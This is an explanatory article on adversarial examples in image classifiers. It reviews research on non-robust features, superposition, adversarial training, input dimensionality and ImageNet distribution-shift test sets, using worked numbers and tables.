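For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f turns each input x into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data distribution. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it still points to the right label on average after the worst perturbation δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

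E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above 0 but doesn't meet the second even for γ = 0. In the worked model, an attack that moves every value by 0.06 lowers the average of the weak features from 0.95 to −0.95 on this scale, but lowers the reliable feature only from 0.90 to 0.84.

Under these definitions, every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data, as Nakkiran (2019) points out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. For example, one could take a robust feature that separates cats from dogs and add a term that is zero for every real photograph but becomes huge after a tiny perturbation. The sum is useful and non-robust, although the added term predicts nothing. An experiment therefore has to show that the fragile patterns themselves carry information about the label.

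### A training set that looks mislabelled

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training photographs show ten kinds of animal and vehicle. It had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class on the list, so every cat gets the target "deer".
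3. Change the image slightly, in 100 small steps, to make the network classify it as the target. The total change is so small that, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, it would move each by about 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The team repeated this on part of ImageNet, with the images sorted into nine groups of animals.

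| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, pictures of cats receive every label about equally often, so their visible content barely helps predict the label. With fixed targets, a network that learned from the visible content would label every cat a deer and score close to 0% on the test. The network trained with fixed targets scored 43.7%, so it must have learned much from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

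The fixed-target version also rules out an odd case that the definitions allow, in which a feature combines a useful part with a fragile part that predicts nothing. If the perturbations had changed only the fragile part, the useful part would still have indicated the original class, and the network would have learned the wrong labels.

To measure how often the network followed the visible content, the team scored it against the shifted labels, so that "deer" counted as correct for a cat. Its predictions matched the shifted labels for 16.2% of test images and the true labels for 43.7%. The team also built a fixed-target set by attacking a network trained to resist such perturbations. A network trained on that set matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time and the true labels only 5.8% of the time. Small perturbations therefore teach the true classes only if they come from a network that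 uses non-robust features.

This may also explain why adversarial examples transfer, that is, why a perturbation made to fool one network often fools others trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if the networks share non-robust features.

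### Did the information leak from somewhere else?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with them, but the perturbation moves the feature 0.1 towards the assigned label. This creates a weak correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the random-target images, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Some of the 63.3% may therefore come from robust features, and a more complex classifier might have found more of them.

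The same classifier scored 6.8%, below chance, when trained on the fixed-target images. In the example, the feature in these images still has a value of 0.9 in the direction of the wrong label after the perturbation. The lower of the two headline results, 43.7%, is therefore the better evidence.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the information leaks from the first network through the labels. He trained a network briefly, to about 63% accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images. He then kept only the 18,768 images it had labelled wrongly, without altering them. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the correctly labelled test set. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label photographs of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained on the photographs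 with these labels recognised 91.0% of real digits.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this is learning features by another route. If the first network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, the second can learn that green suggests "frog", which is often true. This seems right, because the second network can only do well on real photographs if the first network's rule works on them. A leak therefore doesn't make the patterns less predictive. But Wallace's results show that the second network didn't have to find the patterns in natural images itself. In the main experiment, the first network had already selected them and written them into the images.

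*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether other training methods can use these patterns. The researchers made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and one with only non-robust features. They trained networks on each version with labels and with three methods that don't use labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. After training without labels, they added a simple classifier to measure how much the networks had learned. With robust features, the worst of the four methods kept 79% of the accuracy it reached on the original images, while the worst with non-robust features kept only 31%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

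Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts of the training method and not real features of the images. The transfer result supports this conclusion because it suggests that networks trained in different ways are sensitive to different patterns. The low accuracies are weaker evidence, because a method that fills in missing parts of a picture gains little from patterns too faint to see and may not learn them even if they predict the label well.

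### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and looked for perturbations that fooled the original network f while the extra networks f₁, …, f₁₀ still gave the correct answer y. For a target class t, the attack minimises

ℓ(f(x), t) + the average of ℓ(fᵢ(x), y) over the ten extra networks.

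These perturbations fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. An ordinary attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation.

| Perturbations used in training | Matches the true labels | Matches the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, limit on each value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
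| Nakkiran's, limit on each value | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, limit on total size | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total size | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned the visible content and almost nothing else. He also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile patterns. His images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can separate the two classes even if an attacker changes each pixel by almost half of the range from black to white. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 images, including those with wrong labels, changed its answer for nearly every test image after a change of half a percent of that range. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The vulnerability came from memorising exceptions,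 which also contributed to the Waterbirds failures.

Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing faults in the networks therefore won't remove the problem. They also note that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer to other networks and that networks learn nothing from them, which fits their explanation of transfer.

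They argue that networks trained on the fixed-target images prefer the invisible patterns to the visible ones, because 43.7% is more than 16.2%, but this preference seems to depend on details such as the size of the perturbations and of the network. In the first row of Nakkiran's table, an ordinary attack with larger perturbations and a smaller network produced the opposite preference. The networks in both experiments still scored well above chance on the true labels, which is enough to support the main claim.

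### Storing more features than there is room for

A newer explanation looks at how a network stores features. Suppose a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A space with 500 dimensions has room for 500 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that if it lets the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This usually does little harm, because only a few features are present in any one image. The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

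aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ) over all the other features i.

Suppose 200 features unrelated to deer each overlap with "deer" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by only 0.05 raises the reading for "deer" by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if "deer" had gone from absent to fully present. Small contributions add up the same way in linear classifiers, but here they come from features inside the network.

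Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each one is rarely present, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how rare the features were. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack. The main exception was when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which made the networks less vulnerable for a while. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition.

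Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so they tested only whether robustness affects it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a classifier's activations with a small number of features at a time. It described robust classifiers more accurately, which suggests that they had less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features than ordinary images did, 351 compared with 126 in the last stage of an ordinary classifier. Both findings are indirect evidence, and a robust classifier's activations could be easier to describe for some other reason, although Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of one.

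*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) made the prediction more precise by deriving the most damaging perturbation for a small linear classifier with more classes than internal dimensions. This perturbation changes the evidence for every class, including unrelated ones, in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and the difference between the target class's direction and the correct class's. Perturbations found by an ordinary attack had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is a perfect match and random perturbations scored 0. As the arrangement of features became more similar across networks, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. The team also found the predicted structure in larger image classifiers, and concluded that superposition is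 enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but isn't the only cause.

Gorton and Lewis also offer an untested explanation of the mislabelled training set. They suggest that the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with the target class, and that a new network can learn from these combinations. Their account and that of Ilyas and colleagues imply different remedies. If the fragility comes mostly from crowded storage, a network with enough room could keep all its features and still be robust, but more room won't help if the patterns themselves are faint.

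Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two accounts. He gave the same kind of small network 30 strong features and 70 that were thirty times weaker, to represent non-robust features. Training against attacks made the network drop exactly those 70 in all four settings he tried, while ordinary training dropped none in two of them. With fewer features to store, the network had less superposition. The result fits both accounts, but the design made it likely. The network had to reconstruct its inputs, so dropping a very weak feature added little error, and Elimadi chose settings in which training against attacks was already known to drop more features.

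### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which made the classifier in the worked model ignore its weak features, is also the main method for making neural networks robust to small perturbations. As before, the goal is the lowest loss on the worst perturbation of each example:

minimise over the weights θ: E[max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it. For each batch of images, the algorithm computes which small change to the input values would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, and scales it back if it exceeds the limit. After about ten such steps, it updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Training this way takes about ten times as much computation.

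On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8% but raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 70.9%. They then used the adversarially trained network to filter non-robust features out of the training data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the network's internal activations matched those for the training image. The altered images contained the features that the robust network used and few others. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy, and 21.9% under the same attack. Removing non-robust features from the data therefore provided some robustness without changing the training method, but much less than adversarial training did.

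Li and colleagues found even less robustness when they made similar images and used a stronger set of attacks that limited the change to each value. For the two methods with clear results, networks that learned from these images without labels were right only 0.2% to 2.7% of the time under attack. So the data alone don't determine whether a network is vulnerable.

### Five biomedical datasets

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images from the MedMNIST collection. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes don't dominate. Networks trained only on non-robust features reached 59% on PathMNIST (tissue images), where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), where guessing gives 50%.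 Goh's objection applies because the targets were random, so some of this accuracy may come from traces of robust features.

The team also trained networks adversarially. Their version, TRADES, adds two terms:

the loss on the original image + β × the difference between the network's predictions for the original and perturbed images.

A larger β puts more weight on giving the same answer for both images. The team set β to 5 and let each pixel value change by up to 4 on the scale from 0 to 255. They then tested every network on the ordinary test images and on copies with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression.

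| Training and test images | PathMNIST | OctMNIST (retinal scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ordinary images | 88.6% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary images | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary training, corrupted images | 24.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial training, corrupted images | 45.8% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 10 to 12 percentage points and raised it on corrupted images by 21 to 33. It gave the best results on corrupted images in four of the five datasets. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where the network trained only on non-robust features also did well on corrupted images. So a feature that a deliberate attack can reverse may still remain predictive under blur and noise.

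The team didn't try adding corrupted images to ordinary training, an obvious alternative that might have narrowed the gap. They used a single network design and images of 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than doctors use, so the results may not hold at clinical resolution. They also didn't test on images from other hospitals. Blur, noise and compression mainly alter fine detail, where faint patterns are likely to be, while a new hospital can also change the patients, the equipment and the link between a cue and the disease.

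### From tiny perturbations to natural shifts

Adversarial training does not discourage a network from relying on a shortcut as large as the water behind a bird, because no faint edit can remove it. Conversely, some non-robust features remain predictive in a new dataset. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs for the same ten classes. The network trained on fixed targets scored 44%, the same as on the original test, and the one trained on random targets scored 55%, down from 63%.

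Adversarial training can even make models rely more on shortcuts, according to Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. In the linear model they analyze, this depends on how the attack is limited. Suppose a core feature and a background feature are equally large and always agree in training. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each. An attacker whose total change has length ε can shift the model's output by at most ε times the length of the weight vector. That limit is ε if the model uses only the core feature and 0.71ε if it uses both, so using the background makes the model harder to attack.

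If the attacker can instead change every value by up to ε, it can change the output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This maximum is ε in both cases, so the background offers no advantage. But if the background feature is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on the background alone produces the same output, and the attacker can change that output by at most ε/3. The most robust model then puts no weight on the core feature.

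Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds and a set of household objects photographed from unusual angles. The adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds, and the effect was stronger for attacks that limit the total length of the perturbation, as the analysis predicts. Accuracy under attack also improved when backgrounds were more strongly linked to labels, provided the link still held in the test images. A network can therefore score well against adversarial perturbations partly by relying on the background.

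Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that training on adversarially perturbed data can reduce a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature rather than increase it. They trained a linear classifier on artificial data with one core and one spurious feature, perturbed the data to fool it, and trained a second classifier on the result. They tested the second classifier on data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. When the spurious feature was moderately correlated with the label in training, perturbations that limited the change to each value often made the second classifier rely on that feature less. When the correlation was very strong, this happened only if the two classes were easier to separate by the core feature than by the spurious one.

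For example, suppose the core feature averages 2 in the direction of the label and the spurious one averages 1, with equal noise. An attack that lowers both by 0.5 leaves averages of 1.5 and 0.5, so the core feature goes from twice to three times as strong as the spurious one. If the spurious feature starts out stronger, the attack increases its relative strength instead. Wang and colleagues confirmed this pattern with standard adversarial training, but only on artificial data. In photographs the background is often the easier feature, which would explain why Moayeri and colleagues found that reliance on it increased.

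## The same photographs at four resolutions

A colour photograph of 400 by 400 pixels has 480,000 input values, 39 times as many as the same photograph at 64 by 64. According to several theorems, every classifier must have adversarial examples if its inputs have enough dimensions. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested real photographs by training networks on the same images at several sizes. By their measure, the networks became easier to fool as the images grew. But the theorems don't explain this result, and it depends partly on how one measures perturbation size.

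### Why almost every point is near a boundary

The theorems depend on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half the space.

An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Suppose a classifier calls the image "dark" if its values add up to less than n/2. For images of random noise, this sum has a standard deviation of √(n/12). Moving straight towards the boundary changes every value equally, so moving a distance of 1 changes the sum by √n, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The distance from a noise image to the boundary therefore has a standard deviation of √(1/12), or 0.29, for any n. Nearly all noise images lie within 0.9 of the boundary, although opposite corners of the cube are 111 apart for a 64×64 colour image and 693 apart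 for a 400×400 one.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extend this to boundaries of any shape:

1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Everything outside that class's region then fills at least half.
2. The points within a distance ε of the outside fill at least 1 − e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube.
3. Only the remaining points are safe, meaning that the classifier assigns them to the class and no change of length ε can alter that.
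4. If the images of the class are nowhere more than U times as dense as uniform noise, the safe share of the class is at most

U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

The exponent includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. For uniform noise, U is 1, and at most 0.7% of images are safe from a change of length 1. The formula doesn't contain n, so this limit is the same at any resolution. Spread evenly, a change of length 1 moves each value by 2.3 on the scale from 0 to 255 in a 64-by-64 image, and by 0.37 in a 400-by-400 image.

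### Photographs fill very little of the cube

Photographs are far from uniform noise, and U can be enormous. Shafahi and colleagues show why this matters by enlarging images of handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. A classifier for the large images can be used on the small ones by first copying each pixel into a block, and a classifier for the small images can be used on the large ones by first averaging each block. The unavoidable perturbation is therefore b times as long for the large images, which is the same change per pixel. The enlarged images are concentrated in a smaller share of the cube, and this exactly offsets the effect of the extra dimensions.

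Ordinary networks didn't reach this limit and became easier to fool as the digit images grew. Adversarially trained networks followed the predicted pattern, withstanding perturbations of about twice the length each time the side of the image doubled. Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56-by-56-pixel digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack despite having slightly fewer values, a result the team attributes to the photographs' greater complexity.

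Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Safe images must lie some distance inside their class's region, and in high dimensions very little volume is that far from the edge. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.99 leaves 0.99^3,072 of its volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. Concentrating the images this way doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small region. But if the classes' regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist, by much the same argument as in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

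Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly real classes are packed. They drew a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

The box's typical side length, taken as a geometric mean, is e^(−λ). For photographs of seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96, so the typical side length shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. Photographs of food and AI-generated images showed the same trend.

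If a class fits in a box of volume e^(−λn), its density U must be at least e^(λn) somewhere. Let γ be the mean squared change per value, ε²/n. The limit on the share of safe images is then at least

e^(n(λ − πγ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

The theorem guarantees nothing about small changes to these photographs. Its limit gives no information when it is above 1, and it falls below 1 only when γ exceeds roughly λ/π. That threshold is 0.21 even for the class with the lowest λ, 0.66. Two unrelated images of random noise differ by only 0.17 on the same scale, and the attacks that fool real networks typically change an image by 0.0001 or less.

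The values of λ are rough. Measuring the box requires more images than dimensions, so the team made at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. At 96 pixels there are 27,648 dimensions, which leaves few images to spare, so the team probably underestimated the box's shortest sides. This hardly affects the conclusion, because for γ = 0.0001 any λ above about 0.0003 makes the bound useless. The measurements also don't prove that a robust classifier exists, since the team couldn't establish how far apart the classes are.

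### What happened to 192 networks

The study used three collections: 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food, and 17,411 AI-generated images. For the third collection, the task was to identify which of ten image generators had made each image. The team shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side to change the number of dimensions while keeping the subject the same.

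The researchers used three convolutional networks (MobileNet, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet) and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with text. They made four versions of each: one with no defence, one that compressed images as JPEGs first, one that removed noise first, and one with adversarial training. With four resolutions and three image collections, this made 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

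The attack changed each image in small steps until the network misclassified it. The team recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The table gives some of these figures in millionths, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is each figure multiplied by the number of values in the image.

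| Images and network | Change per value, 64 pixels | Change per value, 400 pixels | Ratio per value | Ratio of total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, CLIP, no defence | 1.74 | 0.173 | 0.10 | 3.9 |
| Seeds, most robust network at each size | 667 | 43.2 | 0.065 | 2.5 |
| Food, most robust network at each size | 316 | 56.8 | 0.18 | 7.0 |
| AI-generated, most robust network at each size | 71.1 | 3.08 | 0.043 | 1.7 |
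| AI-generated, ResNet-50, no defence | 6.93 | 0.0526 | 0.0076 | 0.30 |

The change needed per value fell in every row. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in eleven of the twelve combinations of collection and resolution, but it didn't prevent the fall. The fall was largest for the AI-generated images, where the team suspects networks depend on weaker cues. Networks trained on larger images were usually more accurate to begin with, so they could still make fewer mistakes overall under very small perturbations.

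Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) found a less regular pattern in an earlier experiment, reported in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, in which they resized images of digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. Under most attacks, robustness first rose and then fell as the images grew. They suspect that networks overfitted the smallest images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong answer. On average, these needed between two and four times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack. For seeds the ratio fell from 3.8 at 64 pixels to 2.3 at 400, and for food from 3.6 to 2.6, but for AI-generated images it was higher at 400 pixels than at 64. The team proved that on the cube, choosing the target adds only a fixed distance, however many dimensions there are. With 15 classes of equal volume, that distance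 is about 0.93. However, the proof assumes that the classes are spread out, and the team's own measurements contradict that assumption.

### Distortion per pixel or in total

For the CLIP model on the seed images, the change needed per value fell tenfold, but the total squared distance rose almost fourfold. The total rose for every network on seeds and food. On the AI-generated images, it rose for EfficientNet and CLIP but fell or stayed the same for MobileNet and ResNet-50. So whether larger images made most of these networks easier or harder to fool depends on whether the change is measured per value or in total.

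The change per value is closer than the total squared distance to what a person would notice. If someone doubles the side of a perturbed image by copying pixels, the image looks the same and the change per value stays the same, but the total squared distance is four times as large. A classifier could shrink each 400-pixel image to 64 pixels by averaging and then classify the small version. To fool it, an attacker would need a change per value at least as large as for the small image. The networks trained on 400-pixel images could be fooled by smaller changes than that, so the extra pixels didn't make their fragility unavoidable. Shrinking the images would, however, lose any accuracy that depends on fine detail.

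Total distance is the natural scale for the geometry because the theorem for the cube puts the boundary at a fixed total distance. Unchanged pixels also add nothing to it. If the same change to one pixel could fool a network at any resolution, the mean squared change would be 39 times smaller for an image 400 pixels on a side than for one 64 pixels on a side, because the larger image has more unchanged pixels.

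Resizing also complicates the CLIP result. CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so its network receives 150,528 values whatever the original resolution. An attacker working on a 64-pixel image controls only 12,288 values, and resizing turns changes to them into smooth patterns. At 400 pixels, the attacker can also produce fine patterns. An attacker who is restricted to random directions and controls a twelfth of the dimensions should need about twelve times the squared distance, according to the rule in *Robustness of classifiers*. The observed tenfold difference is close to that, but smooth patterns aren't random directions, and the two sets of images also differ in detail.

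These perturbations are very small on either scale. For CLIP on the seeds, pixel values typically changed by a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale at 64 pixels and by a tenth of a step at 400 pixels. Saving the image in an ordinary file would round the values to whole steps and could undo much of the attack.

### Gradients that grow with the image

Another explanation blames the networks and not the images. Before training, each weight gets a random value. For a unit with d inputs, programmers normally make the weights about 1/√d in size, so that the sum of many random contributions stays about the same size whatever d is. An attacker can make all the contributions push in one direction, as with the weak features in the worked model. If each input moves by ε, the output moves by about

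ε × d × (1/√d) = ε√d.

Going from 64 to 400 pixels multiplies √d by 6.25, so the attacker can make each change 6.25 times smaller. The mean squared change falls 39-fold, and the total distance stays the same. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) proved that the sum of the absolute gradients grows in proportion to √d for many kinds of network at the start of training, almost regardless of how their layers are arranged. A gradient here is the rate at which the output or loss changes with one input value.

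Training could have removed this effect, so the team also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of weights at each size. The summed gradients still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to fool, although their ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The larger photographs contained no new information, and Shafahi and colleagues had proved that such copying doesn't change the best achievable robustness per pixel, so the extra vulnerability must have come from the networks or their training.

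Stronger adversarial training weakened and eventually removed the link between image size and vulnerability, though accuracy began to suffer at about that point. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank real 256-pixel photographs from ImageNet. Vulnerability again grew with size, but adversarial training gave a much better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the extra detail was useful once training limited the gradients.

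This account doesn't accurately predict the effect sizes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured. It predicts that the change per value falls by a factor of 39, but the measured factor was 6 to 23 for the most robust networks and 132 for the undefended ResNet-50 on AI-generated images. The three convolutional networks also started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so a theory about random starting weights applies to them only indirectly.

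### Margin and dimension

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) argues that the distance between classes, as the classifier measures it, predicts robustness better than the number of dimensions does. The paper uses a task with only two images, a white dot and a black dot, each on a grey background. Whatever the image size, an image must change by a distance of about 1 before a fully connected network, in which each unit can use every pixel separately, misclassifies it.

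A network that must give the same answer wherever the dot appears becomes more fragile as the image grows, while the other network, with the same images and number of dimensions, does not. In this task, a network with that constraint can use only the average brightness. If the white dot has a value of 1 and the background 0, an attacker can cancel the dot's contribution by lowering each of the d pixels by 1/d. That change has length 1/√d, which is 1/64 for a 64×64 image and 1/400 for a 400×400 one.

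In another experiment, the input always had 2,000 dimensions, but the team varied how many of them each class occupied. With 50 examples per class, all at right angles to one another, the average distance to an error was 0.106, and with 200 it was 0.060. The team then moved the classes apart by adding a component that all examples of a class shared. At the largest separation, the distances were 0.181 and 0.170, so the number of dimensions the data occupied hardly mattered once the margin was large.

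Singla and colleagues found that networks with less built-in shift invariance were also more robust on several real datasets, though those networks differed in other ways. Shift invariance can't fully explain the effect of resolution, because the change needed per value also fell for OpenAI's CLIP image model, a transformer without built-in shift invariance.

### How many dimensions a class region has

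*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class, called the network's perceptual manifold for that class. For CIFAR-10, an input is in the "cat" manifold if the network gives "cat" a probability above 90%. Most such inputs look nothing like a cat.

To sample the region, the team starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the probability of "cat", keeping all values between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability passes 90%, then repeat the process with new noise, collecting up to a million samples. They estimate the number of dimensions in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances v₁, v₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

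(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. If they vary in two directions with variances 9 and 1, the ratio is 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal in high dimensions. It underestimates the dimension when there are too few samples.

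For an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP's regions were similarly large, even when a string of meaningless letters replaced the description.

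Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions comes close to every possible image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. In their simplified model, a region with d dimensions in a space of D can match a random image in d directions. The remaining directions contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance between the image and the region, which is 510 for a region with 10 dimensions and 2 for one with 3,060.

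They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from an ordinary one with 0% accuracy under attack to adversarially robust ones with more than 70%. The more robust networks generally had class regions with fewer dimensions, and random images were further from those regions. The most robust still had a participation ratio of about 250. Samples from most regions looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks, from regions with participation ratios of 80 to 140, looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. They found the same overall trend in a set of ImageNet networks.

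The correlation doesn't establish that the number of dimensions causes the vulnerability. The samples start as noise, and an ordinary network becomes confident after only a slight change, so they keep almost all the variation of the noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,060. The measure therefore partly reflects how far the method had to move each image, and large gradients would also shorten that distance. However, Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from real photographs closely tracked distances from noise, so the result isn't limited to noise.

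The simplified model also doesn't match the robust networks. The standard attack limit of 8 steps per value allows a squared distance of at most 3.0. In the model, a region with 2,000 dimensions would be at a squared distance of about 180 from a random image, well beyond that limit. But one network with class regions of about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions classified only 43% of images correctly under attack. Real photographs can lie much closer to a class boundary than the model's average distance suggests.

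### From random noise to new settings

Random noise is one link between these results and ordinary distribution shift. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows that in a linear classifier, the error rate under normally distributed noise determines the distance to the nearest error. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the input, or 0.23. The image classifiers in the study were mostly close to this prediction. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would move a linear classifier's boundary only to 0.48.

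The effect of input dimension under other ordinary shifts is still an open question. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested each network on images from the same collection as its training data, at the same resolution. They didn't introduce a new camera, change the backgrounds or alter the link between a cue and a label. Under such shifts, higher resolution could help or harm. Shrinking a chest X-ray might remove the fine traces that identify a scanner, but it might also remove the faint signs of disease. In Waterbirds, shrinking the images to 64 pixels would leave the water behind the bird visible.

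## ImageNet and its re-tests: what the scores measure

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and cardboard cartons. Researchers train networks on 1.28 million of these images and compare the networks' accuracy on a separate 50,000. Other teams have since built new test sets for the same classes, and networks trained on ImageNet usually do worse on them. Accuracy can drop because the new images are harder, because a shortcut the networks relied on no longer works, or because someone chose images that a particular network had misclassified.

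| Test set | Images | Classes | What its makers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Nothing on purpose; new photographs collected the same way |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 in 75 versions | 1,000 | Added noise, blur, weather and digital effects |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches |
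| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 113 | Unusual poses, angles and backgrounds |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Only photographs that one network got wrong |
| ImageNet-W | 50,000 | 1,000 | Added a watermark |

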